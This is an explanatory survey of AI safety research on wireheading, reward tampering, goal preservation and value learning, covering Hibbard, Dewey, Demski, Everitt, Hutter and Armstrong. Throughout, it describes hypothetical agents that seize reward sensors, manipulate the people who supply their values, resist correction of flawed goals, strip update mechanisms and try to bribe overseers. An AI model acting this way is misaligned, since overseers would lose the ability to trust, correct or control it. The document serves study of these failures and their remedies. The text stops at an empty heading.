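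The objection may reflect Hibbard's different reason for honesty, the agent's need for information. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) accepts that this need somewhat restrains an agent from corrupting an observation that it shares with its reward function, but points out that the restraint disappears if the two use different observations. A machine with its own camera on the patient could rewire the monitor without losing any information it needs. Hibbard's utility function uses the agent's full history, so it keeps the restraint wherever the information is useful.

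Everitt and Hutter also tried to find utility functions that barely depend on the sensors and don't require anyone to locate them in the agent's model. They imagine the state as a long string of bits. The same small function scores every short stretch of the string, and the utility is the sum of the scores. If a sensor occupies only a few stretches out of thousands, tampering with it can change only a few terms in the sum.

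The method requires the string to be laid out roughly like the real world, with the delusion confined to a small part of the string. It also requires people to care about all parts of the world about equally, as they might if each place with a happy person counted the same. It would not suit the machine with one patient, because that machine's designer cares far more about one small part of the world than about the rest. Everitt and Hutter present the construction as a suggestion and leave open whether anyone needs it.

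### Demski's easy and hard problems

In a 2017 essay, Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, drew the distinction differently. He credited Dewey with solving what he called the easy problem of wireheading by having the agent judge its plans with its current utility function. Demski compared the change to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. A reward maximizer tries to maximize the output of whatever function ends up in its utility module, while Dewey's agent pursues what its current function values.

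The hard problem arises when nobody can write the right utility function, for instance because the agent must satisfy a person whose wishes it has to infer. The agent may then find it easier to manipulate the person into being satisfied. Demski wasn't convinced that Dewey's pool of utility functions would solve this, or at least he found it unclear how to set up the uncertainty correctly.

A reader asked Demski where the delusion box belonged, since neither problem seemed to include it. He answered that it also had an easy and a hard version. A model-based utility solves the easy version, because an agent that knows the box shows it false observations will not count them as success. The hard version remains because no one can give an agent a perfect model of the real world. On this view, Hibbard's design adds something to Dewey's that is not apparent from the shared definition, since an agent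 can evaluate plans with its current utility function and still count false observations as success.

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* develops the point with a system that learns to build bridges from labeled examples. If the system learns to classify its observations, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can label examples of this trick as failures, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning after the classifier stops.

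In what Demski calls model-utility learning, the system first learns a model of the world by trying to predict well. It then learns a classifier that takes the model's state as input. This is close to Hibbard's design, but with labeled examples instead of a written specification. The system might now reject a trick it has never seen, and for the right reason, that the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. When the model changes, the system can relearn the classifier from the original examples, which also helps with the ontological crises de Blanc described.

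But people have to label the examples, and their labeling is an event in the world that the system models. The rule "situations that people labeled as bridge-building" therefore fits the training data at least as well as the intended rule. More failure examples can't separate the two rules, because every example that fits one also fits the other. The medical machine would make the corresponding mistake if it learned "patients whom the doctors recorded as healthy."

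One reader was frustrated that the method came with no guarantee, and feared that a system might learn the category of things that cause people to label them as good, then create stimuli that would hack a person's brain. Another asked whether the problem was just overfitting, as if a system learned to play the piano in a green room and took the green walls to be part of piano playing. The same reader pointed out that sensory data is also a physical event, so the system might still learn to care only about its own sensors. This is the situation in Everitt and Hutter's counterexample.

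*The Pointers Problem*, a later essay that takes its name from Demski's posts, is about values that depend on latent variables in people's own models, which are things they infer rather than observe. Hibbard's belief that his dogs were resting in the kitchen is an example. The essay calls the problem the main conceptual barrier to making AI pursue human values. A follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates the mismatch between a person's concepts and the machine's from wireheading and human manipulation. A machine that has learned human values and matched the concepts correctly may still have a bad incentive if it is told to maximize those values while it is uncertain about them.

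In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski suggests having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody is labeling anything. The intended rule would count that bridge as a success, unlike the rule about labels. The method works only if the system can explain its learned model in terms people understand, which Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own.

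## Can these agents corrupt their own goals?

Neither Dewey's agent nor Hibbard's has a reason to rewrite its own utility function, because each judges every change by its current function. But an agent that learns its values can still corrupt its goal by steering the evidence toward a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Dewey argued that his value learner could not do this on purpose. Later work shows that his argument needs stronger assumptions than the one he stated.

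### Why an agent keeps its goal

A footnote in Dewey's 2011 paper discusses agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of rooms it cleans, and it expects to clean 100 rooms if it keeps its utility function. It could instead install a function that gives every outcome the top score, but then it would have no reason to clean anything. The robot decides before the switch, so it uses its current function, under which keeping the function scores 100 and replacing it scores 0. It therefore keeps the function.

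The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general case for goal preservation in 2008. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarizes his argument that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to reach a goal that its future self still pursues. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving agent, applies a similar standard to all of its code. It may rewrite any part, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

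Hibbard formalized the argument in Proposition 4 of his 2012 article. Each action in his model includes a choice of the program that will select the next action, so the agent can replace its own decision rule at any step. The current program already selects the actions, both now and later, that score highest by the current utility function, so a different program can at best equal it.

The result depends on constant discounting, where each step of delay reduces a utility's weight by the same proportion. Suppose instead that an agent gives full weight to the present step and half weight to every later one. At step 1 it compares a utility of 0.6 at step 2 with a utility of 1 at step 3. Both are in the future, so they count as 0.3 and 0.5, and the agent prefers to wait. At step 2, however, the 0.6 counts in full and the 1 still counts as 0.5, so the agent would take the 0.6. The agent can foresee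 this at step 1 and would gain 0.2 by rewriting its program to wait.

Hibbard also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. If the environment could read it, somebody might offer to clean 200 rooms in exchange for the robot adopting a different goal, and by its current utility function the robot should accept. If the environment could write it, the agent's code could be changed whatever the agent preferred, as when Ring and Orseau's environment swaps in a "simpleton".

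Finally, he assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, so it keeps its current program when another looks equally good.

The proof does not depend on the content of the utility function, so it also holds for reward maximizers. A reward maximizer would keep its goal, since a future self that had stopped caring about reward would collect less of it. But it can still seize the reward signal, because that requires no change to the goal. Proposition 4 therefore does not show that Hibbard's agent has any advantage over the reward maximizers he wanted to replace.

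### Three ways to score a change

Everitt and colleagues found that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it calculates the value of its future. They compared three agents, each free to make any change to itself at any time.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Program it expects to choose its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one | Installs a function that scores everything 1 |
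| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Doesn't mind whether it changes itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it replace a move with a command that resets its utility function to 1 for every situation. The hedonistic agent sends the command because its future self will then get maximum utility at every step. In the worst case, it afterwards cares only about surviving to keep getting that utility. The realistic agent sees that a future self with the new function would have no reason to win at chess, so it keeps playing.

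An ignorant agent doesn't understand that changing its program will affect its later actions, so all changes look equally good to it, including one that wrecks its circuits. Hibbard's strict-gain rule would stop such an agent from changing itself, but only because it breaks every tie in favor of the present program. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents as well, since it shows only that some optimal program doesn't modify itself. For realistic agents, they prove the stronger result that every optimal program is safe. If a realistic agent rates two programs equally, it has correctly predicted what both would do, so either choice serves the original goal. It could, for instance, adopt a faster version of its own code.

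The designer therefore doesn't have to write penalties for self-modification into the utility function, which would be hard without forbidding useful changes. But the proof assumes the agent knows what each change to itself would do. An agent that had to learn this from experience might make a fatal mistake first. The result also covers only the utility function and the program. A realistic chess agent might still alter the software that reports its wins, which is ordinary reward seizure.

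Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well according to its original utility function, and they list cases where designers would want something else. If the function contains a mistake, the agent will resist correction. If the designers make it explore by trying random actions, and this lowers its expected utility, it may remove the exploration from its code. If its utility function changes as it learns about values, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

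### Learning against one's present values

The last of these is a direct conflict between goal preservation and value learning. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) illustrates it with an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake someone a cake or kill people, and gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. The agent can produce either one cake or three deaths, and can ask which is right before it acts. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce.

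If the agent judged its future by its present weights, it would cause three deaths rather than ask. Causing the deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while asking averages only 1, because half the time the agent would end up baking one cake, which scores 0.5 instead of 1.5. Under Dewey's rule, asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

But Dewey's rule fails if the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it stays silent, its weights remain at 0.5 and three deaths still score 1.5, so it avoids the question. If three cakes had been possible and only one death, the same agent would have given up some utility to ask.

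An agent that judges its future by its present values has a reason to avoid learning new ones. If it instead uses the values it will have later, it has a reason to choose what those values will be. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. He suggests that an agent that learns by asking questions could word them ambiguously, wait to ask until people were tired, or take over the channel that carries the answers and supply them itself.

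### What Dewey's footnote assumes

Dewey had considered the possibility. He says in another footnote that a value learner cannot purposefully shift the probability of a utility function if P obeys the axioms of probability. The reasoning behind this is a rule known as conservation of expected evidence: before making an observation, nobody can expect it to move their belief in a particular direction. For an action a and its possible observations o,

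Σₒ P(o | a) · P(U | o, a) = Σₒ P(U, o | a) = P(U | a) = P(U)

The left side is the average of the probabilities that the agent might assign to U after the observation. The first two steps follow from the axioms. The last step is the further assumption that the agent's choice of action is not evidence about which utility function is right.

For example, the drone that had to deliver a sandwich starts with a weight of 0.5 on delivery to the customer's home. If it calls the customer, the weight will rise to 1 or fall to 0 with equal probability, so the average stays at 0.5. Suppose it can also call a friend who says "home" to every caller. A drone that took this into account would learn nothing from the call. But if its learning rule gives the home function all the weight whenever a voice says "home", the drone can raise that weight from 0.5 to 1 by calling the friend. It has a reason to do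 so if the customer's home is closer.

The drone's rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. For any action, one can multiply the agent's predictions about its history by its rule for learning from that history, and the product is a valid probability distribution over histories and utility functions. But the home function then has probability 0.5 if the drone calls the customer and 1 if it calls the friend. Dewey's condition is therefore too weak. His claim holds if the agent's predictions and its beliefs about values come from one joint distribution in which actions don't affect which function is right. Dewey's formula has separate terms for predictions and values, P(H | ha) and P(U | H), and he leaves both to the designer.

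Armstrong states the missing condition and calls it conservation of expected ethics. It requires that no action change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct, although the answer to a question may change the probability a great deal. An agent that met the condition and foresaw the answer "cake" would already give cake all the weight, so it would gain nothing by staying silent. He also says that Dewey's paper sometimes fails to distinguish between worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

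### A learner that chooses its own evidence

In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the reward is only evidence about an unknown true utility function. When the agent receives reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that assigns s a value other than r. The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts which states and rewards its actions will lead to, including the effects of tampering. C contains its prior weights on the possible utility functions and the rewards each would produce without tampering. Everitt and Hutter show what happens when B and C assign different probabilities to rewards.

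In one example, a chess agent chooses between a neutral position and a lost one, and it can also alter its reward sensor. The agent considers two candidate utility functions. Both give the neutral position 0, but the true function, u₁, gives the lost position −1, while u₂ gives it 1. The agent correctly favors u₁, assigning it a prior weight of 2/3 and u₂ a weight of 1/3.

| Action | u₁ | u₂ | Value to the unconstrained learner |
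|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neutral position, sensor untouched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor untouched | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to see a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives the lost position that score, so the agent rules out u₁ and concludes that it has achieved what it should want. This plan is worth 1, compared with 0 for the honest plan. The agent has made the less likely utility function look certain because that function was easier to satisfy.

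The same thing happens with any pool. Every function that survives a reward of r gives the state a score of r, so their weighted average is r as well:

Σᵤ C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

The expected utility of an action is therefore its expected reward. As long as the pool always contains a function that fits the reward received, the unconstrained learner makes the same choices as a reward maximizer, so learning values gives the designer no benefit.

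### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter repair the learner by allowing an action only if B assigns each reward the same probability as C does in every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor untouched, both assign a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1, so the constraint permits the action. With the sensor fixed at 1, B assigns a probability of 1 to a reward of 1, while C still assigns it 1/3, so the constraint forbids that action.

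For the permitted actions, Bayes' rule restores the balance that Dewey's footnote requires:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

Since B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel, and the remaining probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to 1. The agent expects to end with the weights it started with, so it judges states by those weights. The neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now tries not to lose. It can still learn from the reward it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

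The constraint's great advantage is that the designer doesn't have to recognize tampering. Even if the designer can't read the agent's internal states, they can ask it for the two probabilities and compare them. Some tampering may still pass the test, though. Everitt and Hutter say that a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would pass in the chess example. By their definition, it would pass in the neutral position but not in the lost one, where a reward of 1 would have a probability of 2/3 under B but 1/3 under C.

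The toy model used to test the constraint had 20 states, which combined five positions with four sensor conditions: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The pool had ten utility functions, each made from a constant, a straight line and a sine wave. The reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained learner's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor. The constraint usually ruled out the inverted sensor because the prior weights were not symmetric.

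The agent had some help, because it worked out its prior weights from two states that the experimenters knew to be free of tampering. Each state supplies at most seven equations, one for each possible reward, so finding the ten weights required more than one state. The agent could also move to any state and knew exactly what it would find there. The theory behind the experiment covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

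The constrained agent has no motive to avoid learning, because it scores the future by its future weights. If the constraint were dropped and the agent instead maximized expected utility by its current weights, updating them after each reward, it would make the same choices for a single step. Over a longer sequence, however, its utility function would change slightly at every step, and it would try to avoid learning so that its later selves kept its present utility function.

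Everitt and Hutter also describe the single joint distribution that would make the constraint unnecessary:

P(u, s, i, r | a) = C(u) · B(s | a) · C(i | s, u) · B(r | s, i)

Here i is the reward before tampering, r is the reward the agent sees, and the last term describes how the sensor's state turns i into r. The first term doesn't include the action, as Dewey's footnote requires. An agent that learned using this distribution would know that a sensor fixed at 1 reports 1 whichever function is true. Its weights would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing would be worth −1/3 whatever it did to the sensor. But a designer would have to specify B(r | s, i), which means stating what every possible state does to the reward. They fear this is too hard in most settings. A designer who managed it could tell the agent to maximize i, which would probably eliminate the wireheading problem.

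### When the average stays the same

Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough to stop manipulation. Armstrong returns to the cake-or-death agent, which can now make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. With weights of 0.5, it expects to make three of the easy thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right choice is the hard one, it would rather not hear, because it would then make one of the hard thing, for a utility of 1. But the expected weight on cake and on death is 0.5 each with or without the message, so conservation of expected ethics still holds.

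His remedy is to require the balance given any fact h:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

If death is easy, the message would rule death out, so the agent must already give death no weight on that assumption. The agent then gains nothing by staying ignorant. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

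Orseau, who had helped to invent the delusion box, co-wrote *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020), which names the two standards. A learning process is unriggable if no choice of actions changes the expected reward function. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine which function is right and the agent only discovers them. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

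Their example is a coin toss before a game of chess. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two rewards without changing which side it plays. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. This reverses what its designers wanted without changing any probability, so Dewey's footnote would not protect the goal even if it were right about the probabilities.

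Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes also lead to the same best behavior, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. The counterpart may also require peculiar goals. In one of their examples, it has to include a goal equal to one and a half times one reward function minus half of another.

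### A child who asks for career advice

The other examples in the 2020 paper concern a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks a parent which. The child treats the first answer as final. Reward is easier to get from banking, which is worth 10, than from medicine, which is worth 1. If both parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact about the world, and the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it picks its own career by picking a parent. The child would ask the mother even if doing so carried a penalty of 1, since the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 from medicine. With that penalty, however, asking the mother is worse than asking the father for both a future banker and a future doctor.

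Armstrong and colleagues prove that this kind of waste is typical of riggable processes. For any such process, one can change which reward functions its outcomes stand for so that the best plan is certain to lose reward, whichever function turns out to be right. An agent with an unriggable process never loses reward in this way.

The agents trained on a small grid with money to the north (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope to the south (worth 1 to a doctor), the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepted the answer of the first parent it asked. A second, "counterfactual" agent accepted the answer the mother would give if asked, and it didn't have to visit her if it already knew her answer.

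| What the agents believe about the parents | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because banking counts in full only after it hears the answer. In the second, it can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it asks neither and heads for the money, which still counts at half weight. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. The experimenters chose the mother's answer as the standard of correctness, which partly explains the losses in the second and third cases, but the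 unnecessary walk in the first case would be a loss under any standard.

### Making the agent unable to gain

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general repair. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximize whatever reward function somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write it itself. If the instruction instead refers to the function that somebody *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence about what would otherwise have been there. For any learning process, the designer picks a default way of acting and defines the right function as the one the process would have reached under that default:

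P(R | μ) = Σ_H P(H | default, μ) · P(R | H)

Here μ is the environment, R is a reward function and H is a complete history. The agent's real actions don't appear, so they can't influence the answer. The agent must still be able to work out what would have happened, and the designer must choose a default that would have led to the right reward function.

Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent for any change of values, so that it doesn't care whether the change happens. Suppose an agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt v. Its score becomes

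v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it doesn't switch)

If the agent expects 4 from v after switching and would have expected 10 from u, the formula subtracts 4 and adds 10, so the agent expects 10 either way. He proves that such an agent acts only on u before the switch and only on v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

This indifference has drawbacks. The agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. According to Armstrong, it might also let the mechanism for changing its values decay, or build other agents without that mechanism. The agent also has no incentive to learn, and the formula doesn't specify which values it should end up with.

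### What a fixed goal avoids and gives up

Hibbard's fixed specification and Dewey's observation-utility maximizer avoid most of this problem. If the utility function is final, no answer from a parent or referee can change it, so the agent has no motive to influence the answer. The agent may still tamper with its sensors if the function is badly written, and Hibbard's agent might gain by influencing which model of the world it learns.

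The reasoning that stops such an agent from corrupting a good goal also leads it to resist when people try to correct a bad one. If doctors tried to repair the definition of "well" that led the medical machine to sedate its patient, the machine would resist, because treatment scores lower than sedation under its present definition.

A value learner can accept correction, but it then has an incentive to manipulate whatever the correction depends on. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They then face the same difficulty as someone writing one of Hibbard's specifications.

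## How did Hibbard's design change after 2012?

After *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard had the agent learn values from people instead of relying on designers to describe what they want. This brought him closer to Dewey, whose agent learns what to value, and to Yudkowsky, who doubted that anyone could write human values down. Hibbard's agent still calculates utility from a learned model of the world, but the model now includes individual people, and the agent uses it to simulate how they would rate possible futures.

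Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a powerful agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to compute pi, but which might destroy humanity to get more computing power. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 paper for the AGI-12 conference, Hibbard replied that an agent takes such actions only if they raise its utility, so an agent whose utility rises with human health and well-being has no reason to harm people for their resources.

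The utility function then has to match what people value, and Hibbard accepted Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion that people cannot accurately write this down. In one experiment they cite, men chose between photographs of two women, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had outperformed rules written by linguists. But a machine needs to be powerful to learn human values, and it isn't safe until it knows them. He therefore divided the work between two agents, one that learns without acting and another that acts on what the first has learned.

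### Learning without acting

The first agent observes people and their surroundings for a period set by its designers. It then reports the most probable program for everything it has observed:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h₀ | q) · 4^(−|q|)

Here h₀ is the history up to the end of training and |q| is the length of program q in bits. Each extra bit now divides a program's starting weight by four instead of two, so that the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

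Hibbard proves that a computer could find q₀ in a finite time. One candidate program stores the recorded observations and plays them back, so it gives the history a probability of 1. If this program is n bits long, its score is 4⁻ⁿ. Any longer program scores less, so the search can stop at n bits. With n = 10, the computer would have to try 2,046 programs, but a real history would need an enormous n, and each extra bit roughly doubles the number of programs.

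The agent needs a history that includes actions to learn how the world responds to them. In Hibbard's design, many "surrogate" agents of about human intelligence act in its place, talking with people and observing their replies. In his later book, each surrogate talks to only one person and never to the other surrogates, so none can build a model of society.

Hibbard also proves that the learning agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. A program's score depends only on the program and on h₀, which is already complete when the agent reports, so the agent cannot raise the score by what it reports. The agent also does not predict how people will use the model. The proof does not cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes are safe, so the first stage depends on the assumption that safe human-level AI is possible.

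### Asking a model of Anna

The second agent acts in the world. Its designers give it a list of the people alive when it starts, and it consults the model of each person on the list.

1. The agent uses q₀ to work out a possible future, z′.
2. It connects that future to the model of Anna as she was at the end of training, so that the modeled Anna can look and listen around a short stretch of it.
3. It asks her to rate the future from 0 to 1.

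The model contains chance events, so Anna may answer differently from one run to the next, or not answer within the time limit. The agent averages the answers it gets:

r(z₀, z′) = Σ P(z″ | z₀) · w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z₀)

Here z₀ is a possible state of the modeled world, including its past, at the end of training. Each z″ is a continuation in which Anna answers, and w(z″) is her rating. If she answers 0.8 in 60 percent of runs, 0.6 in 20 percent, and not at all in the rest, the result is (0.48 + 0.12) / 0.8 = 0.75.

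The agent cannot be sure which z₀ is right, so it averages again:

R(z′) = Σ P(z₀ | h₀, q₀) · r(z₀, z′)

It does this for all N people on the list and combines their ratings into the utility of a history h′:

u(h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′, q₀) · [f(R₁(z′)) + … + f(R_N(z′))] / N

The function f gives more weight to improvements for people with low ratings. Hibbard requires only that f keep rising but become less steep. One such function is f(x) = (3x − x²)/2. Raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.14.

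Designers do not have to understand how the model represents Anna, because the agent questions the modeled Anna in ordinary language. This partly answers Everitt and Hutter's doubt that designers could find the right part of a learned model. The modeled Anna also reacts to particular futures, including many that the real Anna would never have thought of when describing her values.

### Why the agent asks Anna as she is now

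Hibbard first considers having each modeled person rate the future as someone living in it. But the agent would then have a reason to make people easier to satisfy, which he compares to the problem Dewey raised about reward maximizers. A drawing in his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014, revised 2015) shows an agent that first earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps him.

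Suppose the agent can either do useful work for Anna or operate on her so that everything pleases her.

| Plan | Rating by Anna as she will be afterwards | Rating by Anna as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| Do useful work for her | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Operate on her brain | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An agent that uses Anna's later ratings operates on her to raise them, while one that uses her present ratings does the work, because changing Anna cannot change what she thinks now. The formula for R(z′) therefore uses the ratings of the person as she is in z₀ to evaluate the future in z′.

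The design fixes the list of people for the same reason. If two people rate the world at 0.5 and the agent creates eight more who would rate anything at 1, the average over all ten is 0.9. With a fixed list, only the original two count and the average is still 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by creating easily pleased people.

Hibbard calls this problem corruption of the reward generator, since people's judgments generate the reward. He says it is sometimes called wireheading, and he credits Hutter with pointing out in 2005 that an AI rewarded by people might manipulate or threaten them. He now concedes that his 2001 proposal had this problem, because a machine reinforced by expressions of happiness might alter people to make them express more happiness. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection, although the machine he described would have replaced the people.

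### From two histories to three

In the book, Hibbard gives the utility function a separate argument for each history it depends on. The two-argument version, u(hₘ, h), judges h using a model learned from hₘ. The three-argument version, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′), adds a history hₓ that determines when the people judging h′ live. The acting agent sets hₓ equal to hₘ, so people as they are now judge the future h′. If it set hₓ equal to h′, people in the future would judge their own time, and the agent could increase its utility by altering them.

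The extra history protects against a problem that model-based utility alone does not prevent. In his chapter on self-delusion, Hibbard defends model-based utility with a picture of a man holding a syringe and imagining life as an addict. The man cares about his health, family, friends and work, foresees that addiction would make him neglect them, and puts the drug aside. Hibbard had given the same explanation in 2013 for why he was not a methamphetamine addict.

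Hibbard says that similar logic keeps his agents from deluding themselves, but the reasons differ. The man stays off the drug because he judges his future by his present values, whereas the agents in Hibbard's examples keep observing because they need information. A well-informed agent could still operate on Anna, since it would know exactly what it had done to her. Using her present ratings prevents this, just as the man's present values protect him.

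### When people change their minds

In 2012, Hibbard left open whether the second agent should update its list of people and relearn their values. He thought updating could be risky, but that without it the agent would lose touch with people as they changed. In the book, he decides that the agent must update, asking whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He suggests that the people already on the list could decide by consensus who joins it.

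People who die stay on the list with a rating of 0. Suppose nine people rate the world at 0.8 and one rates it at 0.2, for an average of 0.74. If the agent dropped the dead from the list, the unhappy person's death would raise the average to 0.8. Counting that person as 0 lowers the average to 0.72 instead. Hibbard had set a similar condition in his 2006 dispute with Yudkowsky.

Regular updates create another difficulty, because an agent that protects its current utility function has a reason to remove them from its program. It could also try to keep people from changing their minds, so that the next update leaves its goal the same.

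Hibbard's remedy is a "self-modeling" agent. It calculates how much value followed each of its past actions and learns from that record to predict the value of its next action. Because the record includes updates to the standard of value, the agent learns the changing standard instead of defending its current one. In Muehlhauser's interview for MIRI, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls this one of his book's more novel ideas. He compares the agent to DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which also learns to predict the value of each action.

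But if people at each step judge what follows, the agent might learn that altering them leads to higher scores later. Hibbard adds a filter that compares two ratings of the same events:

δ = rating by people after the action − rating by people just before it

A positive δ means that people came to like the results more than they would have before. In the strictest version, an action gets a value of 0 if δ is positive at any later time. Two looser versions use the average of δ or its trend. In the example above, operating on Anna gives δ = 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the strictest version gives the action a value of 0.

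A good education can fail the same test. Suppose Anna would have rated a life full of concerts at 0.5 before she had music lessons and rates it at 0.8 afterwards. Then δ is 0.3, and if her new taste lasts, the lessons fail all three versions of the test. Yet Hibbard expects an AI guided by human values to give people better education, and he welcomes the change in values that would follow. To distinguish music lessons from brain surgery, someone would have to specify which changes in people's values are acceptable.

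Hibbard admits that he can't prove the self-modeling agent will keep to its designers' intentions. He proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

### Has the complexity gone away?

With Hibbard's later design, programmers no longer have to list what people value. If a future lacks friendship or freedom, the modeled people can give it a low rating even if no programmer thought of them. This answers Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could write the list, and it resembles the later suggestion that a program could query a language model about what is good.

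Yudkowsky also warned that a powerful optimizer finds extreme cases that satisfy its criterion and lack everything else. In Hibbard's design, the criterion is a high rating after a brief look at a future. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that replays the best experience forever. One excellent day would look the same to Anna whether it was the first or the thousandth, so she would object only if the agent showed her that the days repeat. Hibbard concedes that viewing a future differs from living in it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He expects averaging over many people to smooth out their inconsistencies, but averaging cannot remove an error they all share, such as missing a hidden harm.

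Hibbard is more confident that the agent would avoid disasters. He argues that every sane person would give human extinction almost the lowest possible rating, so no action the agent takes to raise its utility will cause extinction. This follows only if the model, q₀, predicts the extinction. If q₀ is wrong about a new technology, the modeled people will approve a predicted future that does not happen.

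The ratings also have to be comparable between people. Hibbard treats the 0-to-1 scale as a form of "one person, one vote", but someone whose ratings run only from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. He considered following the philosopher John Rawls and maximizing the lowest rating, but decided that helping only the least contented would be politically unrealistic and that one inconsolable person could leave the system with nothing to improve. The function f is his compromise. He acknowledges that a majority could still tyrannize a minority, and that the design is intrusive because the AI has to model everyone in detail.

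Hibbard's second agent has less reason to ask questions than Dewey's value learner. Suppose training leaves it unsure whether Anna wants a quiet life or a busy one. Its weights P(z₀ | h₀, q₀) depend only on the history up to the end of training, so when it evaluates a plan to ask her and follow her answer, it leaves out the value of what it would learn, which Dewey's rule includes. Hibbard's agent would still take her answer into account at its next update.

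Hibbard thought Dewey had left out the essential step of specifying how evidence changes the weights in the pool of utility functions. His own design specifies this, but it requires a fixed way of questioning people.

A second AGI-12 paper by Hibbard, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes running a planned agent inside the learned model so that designers can explore the future it would choose and catch mistakes before it acts. They could zoom in on places, move through time and compare statistics on health or wealth. For example, a designer who had defined "well" by vital signs would see wards full of sedated patients. The simulation need not predict the real future accurately, because it is meant to show what the agent expects its actions to achieve.

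Hibbard worried that the simulated agent might try to bribe its viewers, for instance by promising to work for them in the real world. He therefore gave it no utility after the simulation's last step and let nobody view the simulation until it had finished. He considered the users the greatest risk, because they might be tempted to let the agent act for them. The simulation would also inherit any error in the learned model, so the designers would not see a danger that was missing from the model.

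### The article with Muehlhauser

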